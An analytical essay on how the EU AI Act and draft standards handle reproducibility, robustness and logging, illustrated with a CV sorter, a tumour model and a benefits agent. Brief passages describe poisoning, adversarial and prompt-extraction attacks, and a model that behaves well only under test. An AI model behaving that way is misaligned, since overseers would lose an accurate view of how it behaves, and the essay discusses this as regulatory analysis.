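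*Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, 2025) translates the Act's requirements into practical checks, which gives an idea of how assessors may read them. The checks are organised under the seven headings of the 2019 Guidelines. Technical robustness and safety has seven: stress tests, detection of drifting data, deliberate fault injection, backup components, simulated attacks, handover to a human, and a comparison of the system's confidence with its performance. None of them involves giving the system the same input twice. The introduction applies the word "reproducible" to the link between legal requirements and assurance practices, meaning that the assessment, rather than the system, should be reproducible.

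### Why a language model can answer the same question differently

Older software usually gives the same output for the same input, and so do many simple machine-learning models once trained. Large language models often don't, for two reasons.

One source of variation is deliberate. A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the software draws one at random, favouring the more likely ones. This randomness makes the text more varied, and developers control it with a setting called temperature. At temperature zero, the software always takes the most likely token, so in theory the same prompt should always produce the same answer.

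In practice, the order in which a computer adds numbers can change the result, because it rounds along the way. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits and has to add 1000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1000 + 4, it gets 1004, which it rounds to 1000, and adding the other 4 gives 1000 again. If it starts with 4 + 4, it gets 8, and then 1000 + 8 gives the correct total, 1008, which it rounds to 1010. Real chips keep more digits, but a large model performs billions of such operations for every token.

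The order depends partly on how busy the server is. To save time, the server processes requests from several users together in a batch. The size of the batch can change how the chip divides up its sums, and therefore how the results are rounded. The effect is usually too small to matter, but if two tokens are almost equally likely, it can change which one the model picks. The model then generates the rest of its answer from that different token. An applicant's score could therefore, in principle, depend on how many other people were using the server at the time.

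Horace He and colleagues at the AI company Thinking Machines Lab measured this in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025). They asked an open-weight model, Qwen3-235B, to tell them about the physicist Richard Feynman, and collected 1,000 answers of 1,000 tokens each at temperature zero. They got 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared only 78 times. The answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

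Both are correct, and one prompt to one model is little evidence of how often the variation does harm. In *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings* (2024), Atil and colleagues measured accuracy instead. They ran five models ten times each on eight common tasks, with settings that should have removed the randomness. Accuracy still varied by up to 15% between runs, which is a large gap for a provider who has to declare an accuracy level.

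He's team also fixed the problem by rewriting the routines that do the arithmetic so that batch size no longer affects the order of addition. All 1,000 answers then came out the same, but the new routines were slower. In a separate test on a smaller model, a job that normally took 26 seconds took 42 with an improved version of them. Strict reproducibility is therefore possible at reduced speed, but only whoever runs the server can provide it. A software company whose CV sorter uses another company's language model over the internet can't change how that company's servers do the arithmetic.

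### Why one recipe can produce different models

Fixing the arithmetic makes one trained model give stable answers, but it does not guarantee that a second model trained in the same way will behave like the first. Training normally involves random choices, such as some of the model's starting values and the order of the training examples.

In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (2019), McCoy, Min and Linzen tested how much these choices matter. They trained 100 copies of BERT, a Google language model, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Only the random choices differed between copies; the data and training procedure were the same. The copies performed similarly on the standard test, with accuracy between 83.6% and 84.8%.

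The researchers then tested the copies on pairs of sentences with the subject and object swapped. "The doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply that the lawyer visited the doctor, though both sentences use the same words. Accuracy on these pairs ranged from 0% to 66.2%. Some copies had evidently learned to rely on shared words far more than others, but the standard test did not reveal this difference.

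This is a more serious problem for the Act's approach than rounding errors are. A provider could have declared almost the same accuracy for all 100 copies and kept an honest, signed report on each. If the maker of the CV sorter retrains it every spring using the same method, its declared accuracy may stay at 90% even though one year's model gives weight to relevant experience and the next year's gives weight to rowing. Only a test designed to separate the two would reveal the change, and the provider would have to repeat it after each retraining.

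### The return of the word in the Code of Practice

Reproducibility came back in July 2025 in the Code of Practice, which providers of general-purpose AI models can follow to show that they meet the Act. It appears in the chapter on the most capable models, which the Act classes as posing systemic risk. Article 55 already requires evaluations of these models that follow standardised, up-to-date protocols. Under the Code, companies commit to evaluating them with high scientific and technical rigour, which includes making the evaluations reproducible.

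The Code defines reproducibility as the ability to get consistent results from an evaluation with the same input data, computing methods, code and conditions, so that other researchers and engineers can check the results or improve on them. A company can demonstrate it, for example, through peer review, through successful repetition by an independent party, or by securely giving the AI Office enough of its evaluation data, code and documentation. A company that chose the last option could satisfy the Code without any researcher outside the AI Office seeing the material.

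The wording is close to the expert group's from 2019, but it no longer requires the system's own results to be reproducible. For anyone worried about what a model is optimising for, this is mostly an improvement. The CV sorter that favours rowers could pass a strict test of reproducible outcomes, but a reproducible evaluation lets a sceptical outsider check the company's claim that its model does not favour them.

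An evaluation can also be reproducible when individual answers are not, if it measures how often something happens and uses enough runs. Suppose a model does something dangerous in 1% of its answers, independently each time. A team that collects 100 answers has about a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) of seeing no dangerous ones. If two teams each collect 100, there is about a 46% chance that only one sees the behaviour. With 1,000 answers each, both will almost certainly see it. Setting the temperature to zero would make the teams agree more often, but both could then miss behaviour that appears when users run the model at a higher temperature.

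If a model behaves well in the test environment and badly elsewhere, every team that repeats the test will get the same falsely reassuring result. The Code addresses this with a separate requirement for external validity, meaning that results should be a good guide to how the model behaves outside the test.

The change is harder to defend for high-risk systems. *Reliability and reproducibility*, guidance from the EU-funded research project PANELFIT, points out that reproducing a faulty result helps engineers find out what went wrong. A result that nobody can reproduce is also harder to explain. A rejected applicant who suspects a mistake would want the company to run her CV again and get the same score. The Act gives her no right to a system that can do this, and the Code's rule on evaluations doesn't apply to the CV sorter.

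The Commission checks whether the tests in harmonised standards are reproducible, so these standards could still fill part of the gap, but only if the robustness standard contains tests.

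## Robustness: from safe behaviour to stable performance

Robustness, unlike reproducibility, was kept in the law, but with a narrower meaning. The 2019 Guidelines and the 2020 White Paper both treated resistance to attack as part of robustness. The Commission's 2021 proposal moved attacks to a separate heading, cybersecurity, as Nolte, Rateike and Finck point out in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). Preventing harm in general, which the Guidelines had put under the same heading as robustness, came under Article 9, on risk management.

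That narrowed robustness to stable performance when something goes wrong by accident. The Act defines performance as a system's ability to achieve its intended purpose, which the provider specifies. In the legal sense, a system is therefore robust if it keeps doing what its provider intended when such accidents happen.

### Article 15 in 2021 and in 2024

The Commission's proposal already contained most of Article 15. In January 2022, the only main change that the Council of the European Union's *Presidency compromise text* (2022) listed for this article concerned feedback loops. The larger changes came later in the negotiations, and the European Commission's page on Article 15 has the result:

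| Subject (paragraph in the enacted text) | 2021 proposal | Enacted text |
|---|---|---|
| General duty (1) | An appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity "in the light of their intended purpose" | The same duty, without the words about intended purpose |
| Benchmarks (2) | Nothing | The Commission must encourage benchmarks and measurement methods |
| Declared accuracy (3) | Levels and metrics go into the instructions for use | Unchanged |
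| Errors and faults (4) | Systems "shall be resilient" | Systems "shall be as resilient as possible", and providers must take technical and organisational measures |
| Feedback loops (4) | Providers must address biased outputs with mitigation measures | Providers must also eliminate or reduce the risk as far as possible |
| Attacks (5) | Measures to prevent and control data poisoning, adversarial examples and model flaws | Measures must also detect, respond to and resolve attacks; the list adds model poisoning and confidentiality attacks |

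The words missing from paragraph 1 make little difference, because Article 8 already requires the intended purpose to be taken into account for all the high-risk requirements. The new benchmarks clause is weak. It names measurement and benchmarking authorities as partners, but it sets the Commission no deadline and does not require providers to use any resulting benchmark.

Nobody could have applied the original wording literally, because no system withstands every fault. The switch to "as resilient as possible" therefore relaxes the requirement less than a change from a duty to succeed to a duty to try would suggest. Nolte and colleagues read the new wording as strict. In their view, paragraph 1 states a general principle, and paragraph 4 specifies that an "appropriate" level of robustness means the highest possible one. Against attacks a system need only be "resilient", which they think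 is a slightly lower standard, perhaps because a provider has more control over its own system's faults than over hackers. A court could just as easily hold that "resilient" without a qualifier demands more, but paragraph 5 supports their reading because it only asks for security solutions that are "appropriate to the relevant circumstances and the risks".

Even on the strict reading, "possible" has limits, because Article 9 lets providers balance the requirements against each other. The reason given in the Council's 2022 draft was that some requirements, such as accuracy and robustness, could conflict. Researchers disagree about whether these two do. In some experiments, making a model withstand altered inputs lowered its accuracy on ordinary ones, but other researchers argue that a model can have both. A provider whose product fails can therefore argue that making it more robust would have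 reduced its accuracy too much, and the authority will need its own expert to check that claim.

Paragraph 4 suggests technical redundancy, such as backups and fail-safe plans, as one way to achieve robustness. Redundancy works well when a server crashes, but a backup copy of the same model makes the same mistakes as the original. Handling those mistakes requires a different kind of fallback, such as switching to fixed rules or to a person, as the expert group suggested in 2019.

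The organisational measures could be as simple as a rule that staff retest the CV sorter whenever a customer changes its application form. Oddly, paragraph 5 does not mention organisational measures, although EU laws on data protection and network security require them against attacks.

The clause on feedback loops applies to systems that keep learning after sale. Suppose the CV sorter updates itself using the later job performance of the people the employer hired. It then learns only about applicants it ranked highly. If it wrongly marks down people who are changing careers, the employer hires none of them, and the system gets no data that could correct the mistake.

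A system that has stopped learning can also change the data it receives. Film recommendations, for example, gradually change what viewers like, so a model with fixed settings may become less accurate. The clause does not mention such systems, but Nolte and colleagues argue that paragraph 1 may still require providers to address the problem because it reduces accuracy.

Paragraph 5 lists the attacks that providers must guard against where appropriate. Data poisoning plants false examples in the training data. Model poisoning tampers with a ready-made component that the provider builds on. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, often too subtly for a human to notice, to make the model produce a wrong output. Confidentiality attacks extract the training data or the model itself. The list ends with "model flaws", which is not a kind of attack and has no settled meaning in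 machine learning. Nolte and colleagues suggest reading it as flaws that make an attack possible.

### Two ways to measure robustness

Researchers have more exact definitions than the Act does. One concerns a single prediction. Take a model f that gives each input x a label, such as "tumour" or "no tumour". Its prediction at x is stable within a radius ε if

f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε

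where ‖x′ − x‖ is the distance between the altered input and the original. The largest radius for which this holds is the maximal safe radius. For text, researchers can count distance in word substitutions.

The calculation is easy for a simple model. Suppose the model measures two features of a scan, a and b, and reports a tumour if 3a + 4b is more than 10. A scan with a = 4 and b = 2 scores 20, which is 10 above the threshold. The shortest distance from this scan to the border between the two diagnoses is 10/√(3² + 4²) = 2, so no change smaller than 2 can alter the diagnosis. In a large neural network, this border has a far more complicated shape, and finding the exact radius is usually impractical.

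A model can have a large safe radius and still give bad answers. A model that outputs "no tumour" for every scan has an unlimited safe radius, and a CV sorter can be very stable while unfairly favouring applicants who row. Some small changes should also change the answer. Deleting "no" from "no experience of management" is a tiny edit to a CV, but a useful sorter would respond to it.

The other definition concerns many inputs at once. Let A(P) be the model's accuracy on data like its training data, and A(Q) its accuracy on the data it meets in use. The performance gap is

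G = A(P) − A(Q)

and a smaller gap means a more robust model. This measure has a blind spot too, since a model that is wrong half the time everywhere has a gap of zero. The gap is therefore informative only next to the accuracy figures themselves.

### A diagnostic model and a new scanner

Nolte and colleagues give a new X-ray machine as an example of a change that can upset a model, because the new images differ slightly in format or appearance. Suppose a company sells a model that looks for lung tumours, and a hospital replaces its scanner. The company tests the model on 1,000 patients with each machine, 100 of whom have a tumour:

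| | Old scanner | New scanner |
|---|---|---|
| Tumours found, out of 100 | 90 | 70 |
| Healthy patients cleared, out of 900 | 855 | 846 |
| Overall accuracy | 94.5% | 91.6% |

Overall accuracy falls by only 2.9 percentage points, but the share of tumours found falls by 20 points, and the number of missed tumours triples from 10 to 30. Overall accuracy and the share of tumours found are both legitimate accuracy metrics, and Article 15(3) leaves the choice to the provider. Nolte and colleagues warn that a model may look more robust under one metric than under another, and compare this to "fairness hacking", in which developers pick the fairness measure that makes their system look best.

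The Act does not settle whether the drop is acceptable. A new scanner that works perfectly may not count as an "error, fault or inconsistency" in the environment, although Nolte and colleagues believe that paragraph 4 covers such shifts. If it does, an authority could ask what else was possible. If rival companies trained on images from several makes of scanner and lost only two tumours in a hundred, this company would struggle to argue that its model is as resilient as possible.

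Article 13 helps the hospital somewhat by requiring the instructions for use to state the expected accuracy and robustness, along with any known and foreseeable circumstances that may affect them. Hospitals replace scanners regularly, so the company should have foreseen this change. The technical file must also report accuracy for specific groups of patients, which would show whether the new scanner caused problems mainly for, say, older people.

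However, the company can easily avoid this by writing an intended purpose that covers only the old scanner. Use with the new scanner then falls outside that purpose, and the company has to consider it mainly as foreseeable misuse under Article 9. That article requires the remaining risk to be "acceptable", but again sets no numerical threshold.

### Accidents, attacks and undefined terms

The Act distinguishes accidents from attacks, roughly as researchers do. Nolte and colleagues match paragraph 4 to non-adversarial robustness, which deals with noise and with shifts such as the new scanner, and paragraph 5 to adversarial robustness, which deals with deliberate manipulation. The performance gap suits non-adversarial problems, but the safe radius is better for adversarial ones because it rules out even the worst small change, which is the one attackers look for.

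Some cases fall between security and robustness. An applicant who fills a CV with words known to get a better result from the sorter acts deliberately, but is hardly an "unauthorised third party", since applicants have every right to choose their own words. The software company would have to decide whether this is a security problem, a robustness problem or normal applicant behaviour.

The division also conflicts with older EU law. The Cybersecurity Act of 2019 covers accidental threats as well as deliberate ones. Under Article 42 of the AI Act, a system certified under the Cybersecurity Act counts as meeting Article 15's cybersecurity requirements, so far as the certificate covers them. If a certificate covers both the theft and the accidental loss of data, the older law treats both as cybersecurity, but the AI Act treats accidental loss as a matter of robustness, so it is unclear how much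 the provider has proved. This confusion was avoidable, but the practical damage is probably small, because an authority can still compare the certificate with Article 15 point by point.

Article 15 is also difficult to apply in practice because it covers systems, while most research on robustness tests models. A system also includes sensors, databases, a user interface and the steps that prepare the data. In the hospital, a small program that adjusts the brightness of the new images might restore the model's performance without changing the model. A test of the model alone would miss both that improvement and any fault in the program. Nolte and colleagues conclude that providers must assess each component separately and then combine the results. That is sensible, but somebody also has to test the whole system, because components that pass their own tests can still fail together.

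The supply chain creates another gap. Nolte and colleagues found a cybersecurity duty for the most capable general-purpose models but no explicit robustness duty for any general-purpose model. A company that builds a CV sorter on another firm's language model must make its product as resilient as possible, while the firm that trained the model has no matching duty to protect it against accidental disturbances. If the sorter's maker tests its product and finds that misspellings or odd layouts cause errors, it cannot retrain the model to fix them.

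The Act does not define "consistent" performance, "robustness", "accuracy" or "vulnerability". The preamble refers to "technical robustness" but Article 15 only to "robustness", so a lawyer could argue that the binding text also covers some non-technical kind. Nolte and colleagues propose testing whether a vulnerability is specific to AI by imagining the model replaced with hand-written rules and checking whether the weakness disappears. Data poisoning exploits an AI-specific vulnerability because hand-written rules have no training set, but a stolen password would work against either system. The researchers want standards and Commission guidelines to define the other terms.

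### Robustness of what, and to what

A single definition of robustness may not be enough. *Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025) argues that a system's robustness depends on what has to stay stable ("robustness of what") and what might disturb it ("robustness to what").

Which measure of performance should stay stable depends on which mistakes matter. A filter that picks videos for children should almost never let a harmful one through, even if it blocks some harmless ones. A shop that wants to catch most shoplifters may accept false alarms. For the tumour model, the share of tumours found matters more than overall accuracy. The problems a model should be robust to depend on its use, its data and the type of model. For example, images may be blurred or noisy, and text may contain typos or unusual phrasing.

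Tamponi and colleagues compare two published studies of neural networks that analyse medical images. In one, researchers built a model to detect kidney cancer in tissue slides and tested it against six kinds of deliberate attack, each at three strengths. In the other, researchers trained a model to detect signs of tuberculosis on chest X-rays from a hospital in Shenzhen, China, and tested it on X-rays from the United States. Both teams used the same score, which measures how well a model separates ill patients from healthy ones, and compared it before and after the attacks or the switch to American X-rays, but everything else about the tests differed.

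The comparison shows that the researchers chose different tests, but not that the two uses needed different ones, so it proves a little less than Tamponi and colleagues want it to. Someone could also attack the X-ray model, and the kidney model will also be used on slides from unfamiliar hospitals. A provider with the same freedom could pick whichever test its product passes. If anything, this strengthens Tamponi and colleagues' main argument that standards should guide the choice.

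As a remedy, they propose a general standard that would set out common terms, principles and the minimum evidence required. Standards for particular fields would list the disturbances that a provider should expect at each stage of a system's life, with suitable tests. The European standards bodies would also maintain a repository of good practice, to which providers could propose new methods between official updates. The repository would point to suitable benchmarks and to regulatory sandboxes, which are test environments supervised by national authorities. Under this scheme, a standard for medical imaging could list a change of scanner as something to test, and the company could not then claim that the change was unexpected.

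There is a good case for open wording in the law itself. Article 15 has to cover tumour detection, exam scoring and credit ratings. If legislators had capped the accuracy gap at three points, the tumour model would have passed with its 30 missed cases, while a much less dangerous product with a gap of four points would have failed. Any specific test would also have become outdated quickly, since benchmarks can become obsolete within months, as Tamponi and colleagues themselves note. Vague wording also lets judges deal with cases nobody foresaw.

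These arguments are weaker for standards, which exist to supply the detail. Tamponi and colleagues say the Commission's Joint Research Centre wanted a few general standards that would still be "sufficiently prescriptive and clear" for particular uses, which they consider hardly feasible. They also point out that the Commission's original request to the standards bodies called for at least a range of technical options, with guidance on how to apply them.

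However, their own plan would be slow and expensive. The standards bodies have already missed two deadlines for the general standards, and writing a further set for each field would take years. A general standard could achieve much of the same result if it required every provider to list the changes it expects, test each of them and report more than one metric. This requirement would have exposed the 20-point drop, and its drafters could write it without specialist knowledge of lungs.

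### Attempts to score compliance

Before the standards were ready, Guldimann, Spiridonov and colleagues (2024), in *COMPL-AI Framework*, translated the Act's requirements into tests for language models and ran them on 12 models. For robustness, they measured how far a model's score on a general knowledge exam fell when the questions contained spelling mistakes, dialect or different phrasing. They also made small edits that should change the correct answer, to see whether the model's answer changed, and checked its output for contradictions. For cybersecurity, they tested whether attacks could make models break or reveal their instructions.

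Scores for "technical robustness and safety" ranged from 0.40 for Mistral-7B, a small open model, to 0.83 for GPT-4 Turbo, on a scale from 0 to 1. Smaller models generally did worse. All 12 models are long out of date, so the method is more interesting than the ranking.

The method has two weaknesses as a test of compliance. The scores are simple averages, so good handling of typos can offset a model's vulnerability to being tricked. There is also no pass mark, because the Act sets none. Guldimann and colleagues state that the suite is not an official auditing tool. They also report that every model scored a perfect 1 for protecting users' privacy, because the available tests could not detect memorised personal data in any of them.

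They listed corrigibility, roughly the ability to correct or reverse what a system does, as a requirement under this heading, but had to leave the item blank because they found no clear technical definition or benchmark for it. They took the word from Article 7, which covers adding new uses to the high-risk list. There it refers to whether people can easily correct the *outcome* of using a system. For example, a hospital can correct a wrong diagnosis without being able to correct the model that made it.

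Later attempts have relied more on checklists. Of the seven checks on robustness and safety that Buscemi and colleagues drew up in 2025, five test how a system behaves and two concern safeguards, such as backup components. One of the tests asks whether the provider monitors changes in its data and evaluates the system under them, so the tumour company would at least have to consider the new scanner. *Article 15 — Accuracy, Robustness and Cybersecurity*, from the German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS, went further and reduced the article's requirements to yes-or-no questions. One is whether the provider has completed and recorded tests under difficult or imperfect conditions. The tumour company could truthfully answer "yes" even with the 30 missed cases recorded in its report.

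### The standard that split in two

The European standard on robustness began as part of a much larger document. DIN, the German standards body, dates the start to March 2024 in its project entry *AI trustworthiness framework*. According to StandICT.eu's call for experts, *Contribute robustness and accuracy requirements to the CEN/CLC JTC 21*, the framework was meant to meet five of the Commission's requests: logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy and robustness.

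DIN's entry from May 2025 shows that the committee had by then divided the framework into parts, with accuracy and robustness together in Part 2. The Serbian standards body, ISS, lists the joint part as *prSRPS EN 18229-2:2025*, with a comment period closing on 6 January 2026. The committee then separated the two subjects, starting Part 4 on accuracy and Part 5 on robustness on 4 August 2026. Part 2 became a standard on transparency, but DIN still lists a draft of it for January 2027 under the old title, "Accuracy and robustness", above an abstract about transparency.

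DIN's entry for Part 5 lists a working group and a planned number, EN 18229-5, but no abstract or draft. The drafters can presumably reuse material from the joint version, but they registered the new project only 16 months before the high-risk duties start to apply to listed uses.

The committee may be able to save time, because the exceptional measures of October 2025 let CEN-CENELEC skip the usual formal vote if a draft does well in its public enquiry, and deal with any comments in the next version. If the committee uses this route for Part 5, a detailed objection about missing tests could arrive in time for the enquiry and still not change the first edition.

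The pages on the project do not explain the split. The Commission had asked for accuracy and robustness as separate items, so the new structure fits its request better. But the two are hard to separate in practice, because researchers usually measure robustness as a loss of accuracy. Unless the drafters coordinate, a provider could declare overall accuracy under Part 4 and then choose a more favourable metric for its robustness tests under Part 5.

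For the accuracy part, at least, the committee promises requirements and guidance that are "not specific to any particular sector", according to the abstract reproduced by StandICT.eu. Tamponi and colleagues criticise this approach.

JTC 21 is also writing a more specialised standard for evaluating computer vision systems, which would be relevant to the tumour model. Germany held its public enquiry on the draft from 10 April to 10 June 2026, according to DIN's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The draft includes requirements for implementing accuracy metrics and guidance on choosing and interpreting them. The abstract doesn't mention any level that a system must reach. Tamponi and colleagues also complain that copyright keeps standards from the public, and reading this draft costs at least €149.80.

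### What ISO/IEC 24029 offers in the meantime

Providers who want technical guidance now can turn to ISO/IEC 24029, an international series on the robustness of neural networks. Part 1 surveys existing methods and groups them into formal, statistical and empirical ones. The empirical methods rely on experiments and expert judgement. CEN and CENELEC adopted Part 1 as a European technical report in December 2023, according to Genorma's standards database entry *CEN/CLC ISO/IEC/TR 24029-1:2023* (2023). The report sets no requirements, so following it brings no presumption of conformity.

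Part 2 covers formal methods, which prove that a prediction is stable. In the simple model with the rule 3a + 4b > 10, for example, an engineer can start from the scan with a = 4 and b = 2 and consider every scan with a between 3.5 and 4.5 and b between 1.5 and 2.5. The lowest possible score is 3 × 3.5 + 4 × 1.5 = 16.5. This is above 10, so the model predicts a tumour for every scan in the range, and the engineer doesn't have to test them one by one. In a deep network, the calculated ranges tend to widen from layer to layer, so the method may fail to prove stability even where it exists. CEN and CENELEC had not adopted Part 2 as a European standard when Tamponi and colleagues wrote in late 2025.

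Part 3, on statistical methods, is an ISO/IEC draft. These methods test a sample of the possible inputs instead of proving something about all of them. If an engineer makes 1,000 random alterations to a scan and none changes the diagnosis, she can be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.3% of such alterations would. This is good evidence that accidental alterations will rarely change the diagnosis, but much weaker evidence that the system can withstand an attacker, who needs to find only one alteration that works.

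The series still mostly covers neural networks. In May 2024 ISO/IEC received a proposal for a further part on other kinds of algorithm. Genorma's *ISO/IEC PWI 24029-5* lists the proposal at the earliest stage of development.

The formal methods would be of little use for the hospital's new scanner. They can prove that a model is stable only under small changes to an image, and a different machine usually alters the whole image by far more than that. Statistical methods fit the problem better. The company could use them to estimate how often its model misses tumours on the new machine and how certain that estimate is, but it would still have to decide how many missed tumours are too many.

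## Traceability and logging: from explaining decisions to recording events

In the 2019 Guidelines, the High-Level Expert Group wanted developers to make AI systems traceable by documenting their data sets, how they had gathered and labelled the data, which algorithms they used and what the system decided. tcworld's *Documenting trustworthy AI* quotes the group's explanation that these records help people identify why a decision was wrong and so prevent future mistakes.

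Suppose a town council uses an AI system to process housing benefit claims, and the system wrongly refuses one. For the group, traceability meant having records that would let a clerk follow the error all the way back from the refusal to the algorithm, and from there to training data in which somebody had labelled lodgers as relatives.

### Documentation and logs

Article 11 of the Act requires the provider to write technical documentation before the system goes on sale and to keep it up to date. Article 12 requires the system to record events automatically while it runs. Traceability needs both the documentation and the event records, according to the preamble text on DATUREX's *Recital 71* page.

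| | Technical documentation | Logs |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | How the provider designed, trained and tested the system | What happened while the system was running |
| Author | The provider's staff | The system itself, automatically |
| Minimum storage period | Ten years after the system goes on the market | Six months |

Most of what the 2019 Guidelines listed went into the documentation. Annex IV, included in the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), covers the origin of the training data, how the provider labelled and cleaned it, and the general logic of the algorithms. The provider must also describe what the system "is designed to optimise for". The provider of the housing system, for example, might write that the model predicts whether an experienced clerk would approve a claim. This description is the closest the documentation comes to covering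 a system's goals, but it records only what the provider intended and would be the same if the model had learned something else.

In July 2026 the European Union extended a simplified form for this file from small and medium-sized firms to "small mid-caps", companies that have just outgrown that category. It did not change the wording of the logging rules.

The AI Act's logging rules, set out on the European Commission's *Article 12* page, give logs three purposes. They must help identify situations in which the system may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, or may have changed substantially. They must also help the provider monitor the system after sale and let the deployer monitor it in operation. The article does not mention individual decisions, which the 2019 Guidelines explicitly covered. *Record keeping*, a practical guide to the requirement, notes that the Act gives no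 specific guidance on which data to record.

A different part of the law now covers explanation. Under Article 86, people seriously affected by a decision can ask the deployer what role a listed high-risk system played and what the main elements of the decision were. But no provision requires the log to contain the information needed to answer them, so the council would have to explain its refusal from whatever the software company chose to record.

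Article 19 requires providers to keep logs for a period that suits the system's intended purpose, and for at least six months (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*). The Commission's 2021 proposal had no minimum. Deployers have their own six-month duty under Article 26(6) (*Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality*, 2026). Each party is responsible only for logs under its control, so if a council deploys the software on its own servers, the provider may have no logs to keep. Other laws, especially on data protection, can change the period, and banks store their logs with the records that financial law already requires (Future of Life Institute, copy of Article 19).

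Six months is short for a dispute about benefits. If the council refuses a claim on 10 January and the appeal reaches a court in September, the council may have deleted the log in July. A judge could well decide that a suitable period must cover the time for appeals, but the Act doesn't state this.

### The draft logging standard

JTC 21 submitted its draft standard on logging, CEN's *prEN 18229-1* (2026), to public enquiry on 28 May 2026. The free sample contains the definitions and the start of the requirements, but ends in the first row of a table on levels of traceability. Only the titles of the later clauses are free to read.

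CEN defines an event as a change in the state of something or in a set of circumstances. Its examples include a new sensor reading, a fall in accuracy, a change in security status and a drop in data quality. An expected change that does not happen also counts as an event. If the housing system is supposed to send every refusal to a caseworker and one never arrives, the provider can therefore log the missing handover.

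The 2026 draft first defines traceability broadly, as the ability to trace a system and its history. For Article 12, a note narrows this to whether an authority or the provider can reconstruct enough from the logs to verify that the system was running as the version placed on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. This does little for the wrongly refused claimant, whose refusal could pass both checks because the council used the right version of the software to process a housing claim. Traceability in 2019 was meant to help find out why a decision was wrong, whereas in the draft it is meant to confirm that the product was the approved one and that people used it as approved.

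The provider decides how much traceability its system needs by taking the hazardous situations from its risk assessment and looking up the additional requirements in the table. Under the first row, if a harm is irreversible, the provider must keep logs until someone can identify the harm and attribute it. If a wrongly refused claim leads to an eviction, that could take much longer than the Act's six-month minimum. The rule would therefore partly correct the weakness in that minimum, but only for harms that the provider has identified and accepts are irreversible.

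The table of contents published by DIN lists separate clauses on identifying the events to log, continually reassessing that choice, storage and retention, and log protection and privacy. Further clauses list events for each of the Act's purposes, and a second table summarises them. The titles do not specify how often a provider must reassess its choice or how much protection is enough. VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), an article by the German electrical engineering association, described an earlier draft in which providers use risk management to choose which events to log.

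CEN's draft takes some of its detail from ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard on AI logging, and refers to it in a way that makes parts of it requirements too. Smith (2026) explains in *Two standards, one architecture* that under a 1991 agreement between ISO and CEN, the international committee writes the technical specification and the European committee fits it to EU law.

Under the 2025 version of CEN's *prEN ISO/IEC 24970*, risk determines which events a system should detect, which of them are relevant and which it records. Events that can trigger a log entry include user requests and software errors during ordinary operation, drift or suspected bias detected by automated monitoring, and human intervention. The provider must justify its criteria in the technical documentation, along with any limits it sets on logging because of privacy or storage space.

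According to VDE, the required contents of a log entry centre on errors: the error code, its severity, the operation that failed, and any retries or escalation. These details suit software that crashes, but a refusal based on the wrong household size produces no error code because the software detects no failure.

The drafters acknowledge in their introduction that developers cannot fully know what is important to log until a system is running, so the clause on continual reassessment is more important than its title suggests. If the provider discovers in the fifth month that it should have recorded household size, it can start then but cannot recover the missing entries for earlier claims.

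ISO/IEC 24970 had reached its final draft by June 2026. Portail Qualité's *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg, still listed both standards as under development in July. The European one is planned for publication on 30 May 2027, about six months before the duties start to apply to listed uses.

### What a face match must leave behind

For remote biometric identification, the legislators wrote a minimum list themselves. These systems identify people without their active involvement, typically at a distance, by comparing their faces or other features with a database. Suppose police officers compare a still from a shop's security camera with a database of custody photographs, and the system reports a match. Article 12(3) requires the log to contain at least the following:

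| Required record | Entry for this match |
|---|---|
| Start and end of the use | 14 March 2028, 14:02:10 to 14:03:45 |
| Reference database | Regional custody photographs, 50,000 people |
| Input data that led to the match | The still from the shop's camera |
| People who verified the result | Officers 2207 and 3141 |

An investigator could use this to find out who compared which picture with which database. The list does not include the similarity score, the threshold for a match, the lower-ranked candidates or what the two officers concluded. The log could therefore meet the legal requirements without showing whether the officers agreed with the system.

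The duty to keep input data covers only searches that led to a match. This protects people whom the system scanned and did not recognise, but it also means that if the system repeatedly failed to recognise a wanted person, the log need not contain the images that would prove it.

The draft standard would clarify what "each use" means for a live camera, which could be each face scanned or a whole shift. CEN defines operational use as a continuous period in which the system is active, so one start time and one end time could cover a day of scanning. CEN's contents list also includes a clause on the reference database that DIN's list lacks, although both describe the same draft. The omission is probably an editing error, because the Act requires the reference database to be recorded.

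### What the log of an AI agent can answer

The Act has no such list for AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps and use other software to do so. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, point out that most agents count as AI systems but not necessarily as high-risk ones, so Article 12 does not require logging for many of them. An agent that assesses claims for essential public benefits, however, is on the high-risk list.

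Suppose the council's housing system is an agent built on a language model. A mother with two children applies, and the log contains these entries:

| Time | Entry |
|---|---|
| 09:14:02 | Claim 4417 arrives with a form and two bank statements. The log records the model version. |
| 09:14:06 | The agent queries the income register. Result: €1,940 a month. |
| 09:14:11 | The agent enters a household size of 2 in the benefit calculator. Result: income limit of €1,800. |
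| 09:14:15 | The agent recommends refusal because the income is above the limit. |
| 09:14:52 | Caseworker 17 approves the refusal. |

The household has three members, for whom the limit is €2,200, so the refusal was wrong. Article 12 does not explicitly require any of these entries, but together they would make a good log. They still answer some questions far better than others:

| Question | Type | What the log offers |
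|---|---|---|
| Which household size did the agent use? | What happened | A direct answer |
| Did a person approve the refusal? | What happened | A direct answer, though not whether she read the form |
| Why did the agent enter 2 instead of 3? | Why | Clues, such as the text it extracted from the form |
| Would it have refused without the bank statements? | Why | The inputs for a rerun that could test this |
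| Does it tend towards refusals? | What it was pursuing | Nothing from one claim; perhaps a pattern across many |

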